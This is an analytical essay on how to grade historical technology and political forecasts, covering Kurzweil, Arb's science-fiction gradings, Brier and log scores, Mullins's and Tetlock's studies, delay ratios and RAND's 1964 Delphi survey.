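Luu's 7% is most fairly compared with the 12% of grades for 2019 that were plainly "true", and the two figures are fairly close. The two assessments also partly agree on which forecasts came true. Luu found that Kurzweil's hits tended to be boring, such as the absence of a global economic collapse. The two statements that Armstrong's graders rated most accurate were that the human underclass would still be an issue and that privacy would be too.

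### What Luu thought separated good forecasters from poor ones

Luu graded other futurists just as strictly. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% on roughly the first half of a 1997 book, and Patrick Dixon got 10% on a book from 1998. Some writers were too vague to score. John Naisbitt, who wrote *Megatrends*, made one forecast concrete enough for Luu to judge, and it was wrong.

Luu thinks the poor forecasters shared several habits. They applied one or two big ideas to everything, as Kurzweil did with exponential growth, and they were very sure of themselves. They also knew their subjects only superficially. Dixon, for example, correctly expected phone lines to become cheaper and concluded that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005, even though he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly. Many assumed that a new technology would solve nearly every problem.

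Above all, they didn't study their mistakes. This applied to pessimists as well. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* opened in 1968 by forecasting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When that didn't happen, Ehrlich changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". (A grader therefore needs to record which edition a forecast comes from.)

Luu gave Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 for a list of forecasts Yegge wrote in 2004, but would give him 7 or 8 for getting the direction right. One grader's score for the same list can therefore go from 50% to nearly 90%, depending on the standard. Yegge thought people had been too generous to him. Luu also admired internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s in which Bill Gates and colleagues foresaw that the web browser could become more important than any operating system, but the memos gave too few dates to score.

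Luu credits these people with deep knowledge and with being hard on their own errors. The way Luu chose them biases the comparison. It is also uneven because Yegge was mostly looking five to ten years ahead, which is easier than looking ten or twenty years ahead, as Kurzweil did.

The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his bets on public questions. Luu points out that Caplan mostly takes the safe side against people who have made rash claims. Winning every bet this way shows good judgement about which bets to accept, but the method gives no warning of a big change until that change is nearly certain.

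### Arb's grades for Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Arb scored each forecast by the three science fiction writers as 2 if it was unambiguously right, 1 if ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if unambiguously wrong. Asimov was right about half the time, Clarke about as often, and Heinlein closer to 35% of the time. Spicer's language model regraded one of Asimov's articles and tended to give lower scores than Arb.

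Each forecast also had a separate difficulty score from 1 to 5. A 1 meant that people already generally knew it, a 3 that it was speculative but in line with a trend, and a 5 that there had been no trend to go on. This improves on the gradings of Kurzweil's forecasts because it stops an author from looking good by forecasting the obvious. Karnofsky thought Asimov's hits were the most impressive. He found many of Heinlein's hits, including the forecast that nobody would invent time travel, either obvious or hard to interpret.

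Difficulty is hard to judge once you know what happened, though, and some of Arb's scores are odd. Arb's file on Clarke gives a forecast of "antideath hormone therapy" by 2002 a difficulty of 1, meaning it was generally known, but it couldn't have been because it hasn't happened.

The same file shows how much grades depend on whether a statement is split into separate claims. In a 1986 book, Clarke wrote that by 2019 the descendants of factory robots would increasingly work as undersea explorers, builders, crime fighters, nuclear inspectors, companions and astronauts. Arb graded the jobs separately, giving full marks for the first four and none for companions, whereas a strict grader who treated the sentence as one claim would have given it a single zero. The evidence for builders is a news story about a Japanese company trying out robots on a dam.

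Undated forecasts are even harder to grade. In *Profiles of the Future*, from the early 1960s, Clarke wrote that "the time will certainly come" when surgeons can operate on patients a world away. Arb assigned this a deadline of 1997 and marked it wrong, with the note "Rare and dodgy". In 2001, four years after that deadline, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in France. Clarke also wrote that we "may one day" have machines organising matter "from the atoms upwards". Arb gave this the same deadline and full marks, under the heading "3D printing", but 3D printers don't work with individual atoms, and the forecast is much closer to a molecular assembler. Karnofsky gave priority to forecasts with real dates, so these two may have had little effect on his conclusions.

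Some of Arb's grading errors raised Clarke's score and others lowered it. Arb gave full marks to his statement that the years from 1973 to 1993 brought "no tangible progress in space exploration", though that period included the first space shuttle flights and Voyager 2's visits to Uranus and Neptune. It gave no marks to his forecast of large-scale aquaculture by 2019, though by then farms supplied about half the fish people ate.

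### The dispute over the grading

Karnofsky concluded that the three writers' record was "fine", as part of a larger argument for taking forecasts of advanced AI seriously. Luu objected that he had repeatedly graded their predictions too generously.

One objection is that Karnofsky left out every forecast Arb had scored 1, even though near misses should count as misses. Suppose a writer made 100 forecasts, of which 40 were right, 40 were wrong and 20 scored 1. The hit rate is 50% if you leave out the 20, and 40% if you count them as misses. Luu would leave out the ambiguous forecasts and count the near misses as misses, which seems right to me for claims with definite dates and thresholds.

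Luu's rule is hard to apply to Arb's scores, because a 1 can mean either that a forecast was partly right or that it could hardly be tested. Arb gave a 1 to Clarke's forecast that AI in 2019 would be "flirting with the beginnings of human-level abilities", with the note "Not right but not totally wrong". It also gave a 1 to his forecast that television would remain the greatest source of lowest-common-denominator programming, which it called "essentially unfalsifiable". Anyone applying the rule has to reread the notes and sort the 1s by hand.

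Luu also thought that some of the statements Arb marked right were not forecasts. One was a string of questions about how computers might affect professional sport. Others said that something "may well" happen, which nothing could prove wrong, or that an existing trend would grow somewhat. Arb had warned that the forecasts were usually very vague. Luu objected that Karnofsky still used the hit rates as though they were comparable with rates for precise forecasts.

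Luu's criticism of how Karnofsky used the Kurzweil grades is weaker. Karnofsky took 12% of the 2019 forecasts to be true, which is the share of all grades that were "true". Luu called that number nonsensical because graders could skip statements, and preferred to average each statement's grades. By that method, only 3 of the 105 statements (about 3%) round to "true".

Only four of the 34 graders skipped statements, however, and Armstrong found that excluding those graders changed nothing to two significant figures. Averaging also pulls scores towards the middle. If seven graders out of ten say "true" and three say "false", the average is 2.2, which rounds to "weakly true". The "false" end of the scale shrinks too. By Luu's count, 32 statements, or about 30%, average 4.5 or more, whereas 50% of grades were "false". The 12% and the 3% are both legitimate figures, the first for the share of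 verdicts that were favourable and the second for the share of statements that nearly everyone thought were true.

Luu's argument is stronger for the 2009 grades, because each statement received only about three and one person supplied a large share of them. Luu says that person was Armstrong, but Armstrong thanks a volunteer, Olivia Schaefer, for grading all 172 statements. Even so, giving each of the nine volunteers equal weight changed the totals very little.

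Neither Arb nor Karnofsky seems to have published a direct reply, although Luu thanks Arb's Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech for their comments. Karnofsky had said from the start that others might interpret the results differently, and had linked to the full data. Arb offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell they got corrected. One reader challenged the full marks Arb gave Heinlein's forecast that a giant electronic brain would control all aircraft. Arb agreed the score was a mistake and changed it to ambiguous, but the reader thought it should be zero.

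### What to publish

When Spicer asked people what would make them trust a set of grades, a reader of *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see* asked for a database with the exact wording of every statement, or at least a large random sample. Arb's spreadsheets come close, giving each forecast's original words, source, year, deadline and scores, and often a link to evidence. Their main weakness is the notes, dozens of which just say "trivial ex ante" (obvious beforehand). One such note is on a forecast about clubs whose members nearly kill themselves for the experience. Arb marked that forecast wrong and gave it a difficulty of 4, so the note can't explain either score.

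Armstrong published the full instructions and each volunteer's grades, with names removed, so anyone can recalculate the totals, as Luu did. Only about a quarter of the 2009 grades came with comments, and Armstrong didn't publish those because the volunteers hadn't written them for the public. Without the comments, readers can't tell whether two graders disagreed about the facts or about the meaning of a word.

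A grader who wants others to be able to repeat the work should publish:

- the original passage, its source and edition, and the claim as graded, side by side
- the deadline, whether the author or the grader chose it, and any grace period
- the instructions, and the date on which the grader fixed them
- every grader's separate verdict, with a sentence of reasoning and the evidence behind it
- the statements that nobody could judge and those that nobody looked up, listed separately
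- the total under both a strict and a lenient reading, with the calculation
- a log of corrections that keeps the old grades.

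## Comparing the results with chance, simple methods and stated confidence

By Arb's count, about half of Isaac Asimov's forecasts came true. Whether that is a good record depends on how hard the forecasts were and how sure he was of them. Picking the winner of half the horse races in a season shows great skill, because each race has many runners, but calling half of a series of coin tosses correctly shows none. Someone who was 90% sure of every coin toss would also be badly overconfident.

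Hit rates of half or slightly less are common. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with later events and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true. Experts in a particular technology predicted it no better than anyone else.

### The Brier score

The Brier score takes account of how sure the forecaster was. For a single forecast it is (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For N forecasts, it is the average:

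Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − x)²

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1.

Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 90% chance each, and five of them happen. Each event that happens scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each one that doesn't scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the average is (5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.41. Lower scores are better, and someone who knew nothing about the events could have scored 0.25 by saying 50% every time, whatever happened. If nine of the ten events had happened, the 90% forecasts would have scored 0.09.

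*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) splits the score into two parts. Calibration is the squared gap between the stated probability and the share of events that happened, here (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16. Refinement measures how mixed the results were among events given the same probability, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The two parts add up to 0.41. The forecaster could have removed the 0.16 by saying 50% instead of 90%, but reducing the 0.25 would have required some knowledge of which five events would happen.

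A score of 0.25 is too easy to beat when events are rare. If 10 out of 100 events happen, someone who says 0% every time scores 0.10, and someone who says 10% every time scores 0.09. Most forecasts of transformative technology concern things that don't happen in any given decade, so forecasters should have to beat a score of about 0.09.

Other baselines suggested in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) are a straight-line extension of the existing trend and a poll of broadly educated people taken at the time of the forecast.

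### Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations

Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) assessed the 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by the end of the century. According to Muehlhauser (2017), eight experts from industry and universities separately rated every forecast from 1 ("a truly remarkable prediction") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant one that hadn't happened yet but might. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. This standard is fairly strict, since a forecast would fail if five experts gave it a 2 and three gave it a 3.

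About 45% of the forecasts passed. The judges gave their best ratings to forecasts such as cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. They disagreed most about vague forecasts, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than about half in each of the other eight fields. Albright attributes this difference to trends already visible in 1967, when computing and communication technologies were steadily becoming more capable and cheaper. Falling costs let more people experiment, which kept the trends going. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact and covers only one book's forecasts. Aircraft had also been getting faster for decades by 1967, and that trend stopped soon afterwards.

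Nobody polled other experts about the same 100 items in 1967, so we can't tell how hard they were to forecast. Kahn and Wiener did indicate how confident they were. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion giving each innovation "a great likelihood", and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to happen. He points out that they gave a separate list of "less likely" innovations even odds, within a factor of five, or about 17% to 83%. The probabilities for the main list should therefore have been above 83%.

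They may instead have meant only that 90 to 95 of the items each had a great likelihood of happening, which could be as low as 65%. With 45 hits, assigning 90% to every item gives a Brier score of 0.45, and assigning 65% gives 0.29. Both are worse than the 0.25 from assigning 50% throughout. More lenient judges could have changed that result for the 65% reading, since 58 hits would have brought its score just below 0.25.

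### Grading forecasts by their dates

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) counted a technology forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A ten-year forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. The project began with about 300 forecasts analysed for the US Department of Defense.

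Of the nine attributes Fye and colleagues tested, only the forecasting method and the length of the forecast had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives the success rates as 38% to 39% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. Fye's team removed forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, so we can learn little about those from the 14% figure. The team also found, as Albright had, that forecasts about computers did better than most. Forecasts about robots did too, but the team couldn't tell why from its data.

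Open Philanthropy then paid the same group for a larger, preregistered study, with a target of at least 400 forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including Gordon and Helmer's RAND report, *The Year 2000* and several United Nations reports. Of these, 761 were clear enough to assess. The researchers established what had happened for 435 and dropped 12 of those for extreme errors. About 36% of the remaining 423 succeeded under the same 30% rule.

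The success rates by field were 41% for population, 40% for natural resources, 37% for technology, 31% for energy, 30% for the environment and 18% for the economy. Extending numerical trends was the most successful method, at 49%, compared with 17% for expert opinion.

The comparison of methods is weaker than it looks, because the forecasts for most methods came from only a few documents. Nearly all the expert-opinion forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's panels, so their 17% success rate may mostly reflect one unusually bold report from 1964. Results also varied widely between documents that used the same method. When forecasts extended numerical trends, 19 of 28 succeeded in a NASA report, but only 2 of 10 did in a United Nations report on agriculture.

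### How good is a random guess?

Mullins compared these rates with the success rate of a random guess, which she estimated at 21%. She assumed that an event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, the length of the longest forecast plus the largest error in the sample. A 10-year forecast has a seven-year window for success, so a guess has a 7 in 59 chance, or 12%. A 30-year forecast has a 19-year window, which gives 32%. Averaging over every forecast length from 1 to 36 years gives 21%.

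But the study had no forecasts shorter than ten years, and 252 of the 423 looked more than 20 years ahead. For those 252, the same formula gives a fairer estimate of the success rate from guessing, about 31%, if their lengths were spread evenly. This changes one of the main findings, that accuracy did not depend on length. Mullins reports success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond 20, but the 10-year forecasts beat guessing by about 22 percentage points and the longest ones by only about 6. The longest forecasts did as well as the others largely because the rule allowed them larger errors.

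Mullins also concluded that all seven methods beat random guessing, but the statistical test could not show this. The test was for evidence that a method was worse than guessing, and she took a lack of such evidence as a sign that the method was better. Expert opinion passed even though it scored 17%, against 21% for guessing. The trend methods and the computer models did convincingly beat guessing.

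The grading had problems too. According to the footnotes in Open Philanthropy's version of Muehlhauser's review, the study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1975 NASA correctly forecast that its deep-space stations would have a certain set of antennas in 1985, but the stations already had them in 1972, so the study counted the forecast as wrong by 13 years. It also failed a forecast that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would have jobs in 1990, because the figure had reached 55% in 1985. The actual 1990 figure was 58.5%, so most people would call that forecast a near miss. Muehlhauser didn't find the comparison with random guesses convincing in either this study or the one by Fye's team, and he advises against drawing major conclusions from Mullins's results.

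The two studies also differ on how quickly accuracy falls as people forecast further ahead, which may be because people ask different kinds of questions about the near and far future. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by niplav, found this problem in about 45,000 forecasts from each of two public forecasting sites, Metaculus and PredictionBook, made up to ten years ahead. Across different questions, accuracy was almost unrelated to how far ahead the forecast was made. Among forecasts on the same question, later ones were generally more accurate.

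### Military technology for 2020

Kott and Perconti reached the most favorable conclusion of the four studies. They took 81 forecasts, nearly all for 2020, from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army graded the forecasts in their own areas, giving 637 grades in total, with partial credit for forecasts that were partly right. Kott and Perconti call the overall accuracy "quite high" by several measures. They found a large difference in accuracy between technologies for gathering and processing information and those meant to have physical effects, similar to the one Albright had found.

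The standard for success was generous. A forecast counted as true if anyone in a technologically developed country had a tested prototype, sold the system, or used it even experimentally. This standard is reasonable because armies often don't buy a weapon until they need it, but it makes the results impossible to compare with Mullins's. The forecasts were graded at least two years before the deadline, which put the forecasters at a slight disadvantage.

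Kott and Perconti also removed the caveats from the forecasts. For example, they would change a forecast that a technology might be possible by 2020, given enough progress in some line of research, to a statement that it would be available by then. This made the forecasts easier to grade but removed the forecasters' stated confidence, so nobody can use the results to check calibration.

There is also no baseline for the forecasts' accuracy. One forecast from 2000 was that a tank munition would be laser-guided, but Soviet tanks could already fire laser-guided missiles in the 1980s. Kott and Perconti use the overall accuracy to argue for long-range forecasting, but one would first want to know how many of the 81 technologies already existed or were well into development when the forecasts were made.

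A small study by Parente and Anderson-Parente allows a more natural comparison with chance. In 1981, forecasters sorted 18 possible developments in mental health care into nine that would happen within 30 years and nine that wouldn't. They got 13 right, or 72%. Someone tossing a coin for each would do at least that well about 5% of the time. But someone who predicted that none of the 18 would happen might have matched the forecasters, depending on how many did.

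### Tetlock's experts at five years and at 25

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by writing the questions himself and asking for probabilities. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports how well specialists forecast political and economic events, mostly one to five years ahead. They struggled to beat both well-educated people from other fields and base rates for changes in leadership, policy and the economy.

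Tetlock and colleagues say the book never showed that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, though people often summarise it that way. It had almost no results beyond five years. Tetlock later wrote that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". The decline was small, going by the scores that Open Philanthropy reproduces. For forecasts of one or two years, experts' probabilities were off by about 15 percentage points and accounted for roughly 16% of the variation in outcomes. For longer forecasts, mostly three to five years, the figures were about 16 points and 13%.

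Tetlock had also asked some questions with much longer deadlines. In 1988 he asked 13 people, four of them specialists, how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power and test a bomb within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he put similar questions to 34 people, 11 of them specialists, and added 40 questions about borders and secession. The last outcomes were known by 2022. The table gives the Brier scores that Tetlock and colleagues calculated.

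| Questions | Specialists | Others | Base rate every time | "No change" every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

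All of these scores beat 0.25, even those for always saying "no change", which takes no knowledge. The base-rate column is a tough comparison because it uses the true frequency of change over each period, which nobody could have known in advance. Nuclear specialists still beat the base rate at 10 and 25 years. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the cases where a country went nuclear and 9% to the rest, compared with 52% and 13% for the other forecasters.

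Specialists in borders and secession had no advantage over anyone else. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) favour the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that expertise helps when the causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. Building a bomb takes a fairly well-defined set of steps, whereas borders change for many different reasons.

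The nuclear result supports only a limited conclusion because it depends on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of doing well, and the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. The scale went up in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of all the answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge these limits and present the study as showing that some long-range skill is possible, not how common it is.

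Many forecasters also underestimated how probability accumulates over long periods. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more gave 10- and 25-year forecasts that were too low by this calculation. The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, which may be wrong.

Forecasters can also get a good Brier score by giving a low probability to a disaster that happens not to occur. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, and the others gave 13%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better. If there had been one in those ten years, the specialists' combined score for the 10- and 25-year forecasts would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others.

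For this kind of risk, Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If one forecaster gives a war a 1% chance, another gives it 10%, and the war breaks out, the first gets a Brier score of 0.98, not much worse than the second's 0.81. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 2.3, so the first forecaster's penalty is twice as large.

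### Muehlhauser's reasons for learning little

Muehlhauser reviewed this kind of research in 2019 and concluded, for seven reasons, that it was hard to learn much from it. Some of the reasons concern the forecasts themselves. Gordon and Helmer's panels, for example, expected "reliable" weather forecasts without saying how accurate those had to be. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000, but the two sources Mullins's team found gave substantially different figures, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

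In March 2023, Muehlhauser added a note pointing readers to Tetlock's new results, which deal with several of his objections.

| Muehlhauser's reason | How far the 2023 study by Tetlock and colleagues meets it |
|---|---|
| Forecasts are too vague to judge | Mostly. The questions had definite criteria, though a few border cases were disputable. |
| The facts needed to check them are hard to find | Yes. Nuclear tests and most border changes are public knowledge. |
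| Forecasters rarely say how confident they are | Yes, but only in steps of 10 percentage points. |
| There is no baseline | Yes. It has base rates, "no change" and a group of non-specialists. |
| Forecasters have little incentive to be accurate | Partly. The scoring rewards honest probabilities, but the forecasters were anonymous and in a hurry. |
| The study can't show what made forecasts accurate | No. Specialists may differ from other people in ways besides their knowledge. |
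| Past exercises may not resemble the forecasts we care about | No, at least for technology. The questions were about slow changes in world politics. |

None of the four studies of old forecasts combines stated probabilities with a convincing baseline. Newer projects do collect probabilities. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes one such project, a tournament on threats to humanity, but the tournament's long-range questions will take decades to settle.

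Researchers could do some of the missing work with existing forecasts. Mullins's spreadsheets list the forecasts and the evidence used to grade them, and Muehlhauser thinks they may be useful to someone with a better method. For each of the population and economic forecasts, a researcher could extend the trend in the figures available at the time in a straight line, then check whether the forecast or the line came closer to what happened.

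## Measuring how far the dates were out

A hit rate treats a forecast that came true a few years too late much like one that is still unfulfilled after half a century. The delay ratio tells them apart. It is the actual wait for an event divided by the wait that the forecaster predicted:

Delay ratio = (year it happened − year of the forecast) / (predicted year − year of the forecast)

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. It took 40, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is 40/10, or 4. A ratio of 1 means the date was exactly right, and a ratio below 1 means the event came sooner than predicted. The 30% rule from the studies by Fye's team and Mullins amounts to counting every ratio between 0.7 and 1.3 as a success.

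The ratio makes small errors in short forecasts look large. If you expect something next year and it comes the year after, your ratio is 2, the same as if you had expected a 30-year wait and it lasted 60. The error in years is worth publishing alongside the ratio.

The ordinary average of these ratios can mislead too. If one event takes half as long as predicted (0.5) and another takes twice as long (2), the errors are equal and opposite, but the average is 1.25, which suggests a bias towards early dates. The median of a large set of ratios doesn't have this problem, and neither does the geometric mean, which here is √(0.5 × 2) = 1.

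### Events that have not happened

Eric Drexler reportedly expected in 1986 that molecular assemblers would take about 30 years. Nobody had built one by 2026, 40 years later, so the ratio of the actual wait to the predicted wait is at least 40/30, or 1.33. If there is still no assembler, the ratio will be at least 1.5 in 2031 and 2 in 2046. Such a forecast is censored, meaning that we know only the minimum delay. In a 1993 Wired feature, archived by Elon University, Drexler expected devices to shrink to molecular dimensions around 2015, so that a million of the day's supercomputers would fit in a pocket. A good phone now matches perhaps a few dozen of them, so that forecast's ratio is at least 33/22, or 1.5.

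Unfulfilled forecasts have the longest delays, but graders are often tempted to leave them out because they have no final number. Suppose someone collects ten old forecasts. Five came true, with ratios of 0.8, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 3. The other five are unfulfilled, with ratios so far of 1.1, 1.3, 2, 2 and 4.

- If the grader drops the unfulfilled forecasts, the median ratio is 1.2, which looks respectable.
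- If the grader treats the ratios so far as final, the median of all ten is 1.4. This is still too low, because those five ratios can only rise.
- The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical statisticians use when some patients in a study are still alive, gives a median of 3.

The method goes through the ratios in order and, at each one where a forecast comes true, calculates what share of the forecasts still in the count came true. At 0.8, one of ten does, leaving 90% unfulfilled. At 1, one of nine does, leaving 80%. The forecast censored at 1.1 then drops out of the count, so at 1.2 one of seven comes true, leaving 80% × 6/7, or 69%. After the next censored forecast drops out, one of five comes true at 1.5, leaving 55%. By 3 only two forecasts remain in the count, and when one of them comes true the unfulfilled share falls to 27%. The median is 3 because that is the first ratio at which the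 share is below 50%.

The 3 is a very rough estimate because only two forecasts were left at that point. The method also assumes that forecasts that drop out had the same prospects as those that stay in. That assumption is wrong if some of the technologies are impossible, since their ratios will rise forever.

Forecasts that are not yet due cause the opposite error. Among forecasts made in 2020 for 2040, only those that came true early have a known ratio today, and all of their ratios are below 1. Anyone who drops the rest will conclude that forecasters were far too cautious. People grading recent AI forecasts can easily make this mistake, because the achievements that came sooner than expected are the first they can grade.

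When a forecast gives different dates for different conditions, a grader should use the date for the condition that held. Gordon and Helmer asked their weapons panel for dates under ordinary conditions and under a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, the panel expected a crash programme to at least halve the wait. If a forecast's condition never held, the forecast is void and has no delay ratio. NASA's forecast of a space colony by 1990, for example, depended on public support that never came.

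### RAND's dates from 1964

Gordon and Helmer's survey is a good test because four of its panels together predicted dates for more than 100 events. The experts answered in rounds and saw a summary of the group's answers after each one. Their dates could change considerably from one round to the next.

Of Gordon and Helmer's three examples, the predicted date for personality-altering drugs moved the most. When they asked the science panel about "popular use of personality control drugs", the median date was 2050. They then reworded the item to specify widespread, socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs that produce particular psychological effects, and the median fell to 2000. In the last round, they told the panel why a minority expected a wait of 50 years or more (research had barely begun, and the public would object). The median fell again, to 1983, so the predicted wait had dropped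 from 86 years to 19 in a few months. The panel's membership had also partly changed between rounds, and Gordon and Helmer could not tell how much of the shift came from that.

The experts' answers also moved closer together over the rounds, and the range holding the middle half of the answers to each repeated question typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. Closer agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, but Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* reports that in later RAND experiments, answers that researchers could check did become more accurate over the rounds. Those experiments focused on information that was easy to verify, unlike the date of the first fusion power station. Kreling's *Should we trust the oracle?* describes how researchers went back to the contributors to a Delphi forecast from 1969. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors were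 thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

A later table of predicted and actual dates includes two of the best-known delays from the 1964 RAND survey. It lists automated translation as forecast for 1972 and arriving in 2015, and direct links from stores to banks as forecast for 1974 and arriving in 1985. Gordon and Helmer listed the survey's events in order of their median dates, and both forecasts fit that order, since translation comes just after an item dated 1971 and the bank links come just after one dated 1974.

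Counting from 1964, the ratios are 51/8, or 6.4, for translation and 21/10, or 2.1, for the bank links. Counting from 1963, when the panels began answering, they are 5.8 and 2.0, so the starting year matters little compared with the "actual" dates.

The US Air Force began using a program called Systran to translate Russian technical texts in 1970. If that counts as automated translation, the forecast date was two years too late and the ratio is 0.75. The search engine AltaVista put free translation on the web in 1997, which gives a ratio of 4.1, and Google Translate opened in 2006, which gives 5.3. A date around 2015 makes sense only for translation that reads fluently.

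Gordon and Helmer had told the science panel to date gradual developments from the time when their effect on society would "no longer be negligible". By that standard, the late 1990s or early 2000s seem about right, and 2015 is too late. The automation panel had a stricter item, automatic translation with correct grammar, and its median fell somewhere between 1974 and 1979. The year 2015 suits that item better, and the ratio would then be between 3.4 and 5.1. The later table may have matched one panel's forecast with the other panel's event.

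The forecast was still much too early on most readings, and at least one well-informed person thought so at the time. John Pierce, the research head at Bell Labs who had asked Marvin Minsky how long he would have to wait, sat on a committee that reviewed machine translation. Pierce (1965) reports its view that research should continue for the sake of science, but not in the hope of "any foreseeable improvement in practical translation".

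The date for the bank links is easier to defend. Card companies were approving purchases by computer in 1973, a year before the forecast date, but the forecast covered recording transactions as well as checking credit. Shops that could do both directly with a bank became common only in the 1980s.

The table below adds seven more of the survey's forecasts, with ratios as of 2026.

| Event | Median forecast | What happened | Delay ratio |
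|---|---|---|---|
| World population of 8 billion | 2100 | 2022 | 0.4 |
| Correcting some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 | 2000 | 1.0 |
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | 1969 | 1.25 |
| Direct links from stores to banks | 1974 | 1985 | 2.1 |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | Between 2023 and 2026 | 2.3 to 2.4 |
| Automated language translators | 1972 | Between 1997 and 2015 | 4.1 to 6.4 |
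| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | Not yet | At least 2.1 |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | Not yet | At least 2.8 |
| Permanent base on the Moon | 1984 or earlier | Not yet | At least 3.1 |

These nine forecasts are not a random sample, so they can't show how accurate the whole survey was. Leaving out the censored forecasts in the last three rows lowers the median ratio from at least 2.1 to about 1.7.

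The gene forecast is the most impressive. In 2000, doctors in Paris reported that gene therapy had given working immune systems to babies born without them. A minority of the panel had expected this to take longer or never happen, because they thought doctors would have to intervene in the embryo.

The IQ forecast depended heavily on how the question was worded. Gordon and Helmer first asked the automation panel about machines becoming the most significant intelligence on Earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They changed the question to a machine that comprehends IQ tests and scores above 150, and the median became 1995, with the middle half of answers between 1985 and 2025. They then explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could answer printed questions in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the range narrowed to between 1984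 and 2000. Language models probably reached that mark between 2023 and 2026, depending on whether the test has diagrams. This three-year uncertainty hardly changes the ratio, because the predicted wait was 26 years. The predicted wait for translation was only eight years, so each extra year adds 0.125 to its ratio.

### How sure the panels were

Gordon and Helmer asked three of the panels for two dates per event, one by which it was as likely as not to have happened and one by which they were 90% confident it would have. The wait to the second date was typically 1.8 times the wait to the first. If the panels had been well calibrated, roughly half of the events should have a delay ratio of 1 or less, and nine in ten should have a ratio of 1.8 or less. Six of the nine events in the table have ratios above 1.8. For translation, a multiple of 1.8 puts the 90% date at about 1978, earlier than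 most of the plausible dates for its arrival.

Grading all the events from those panels this way would be a much better test than grading these nine. It would need a written rule for dating each event, and it would have to include the events that have not happened.

RAND's own retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), is less strict about dates and counts automated translators, artificial organs and oral contraception among the predictions that came true. The list is fair as a record of what proved possible, but it leaves out that translation was decades late. The contraceptive forecast has no sensible delay ratio, because the panel's median date was 1970 and American doctors had been prescribing the pill since 1960.

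Bauman points out that the survey's largest error in the other direction was on population, which was nearly at the level forecast for 2100 about 80 years early. The panel expected 8 billion people by 2100, but there were already 7.8 billion in 2020. It also expected 5.1 billion in 2000, when the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the panel's whole range was below a simple extension of past growth. Growth of 2% a year, roughly the rate at the time, would have given about 6.5 billion in 2000, which is closer to the actual figure than the panel's forecast.

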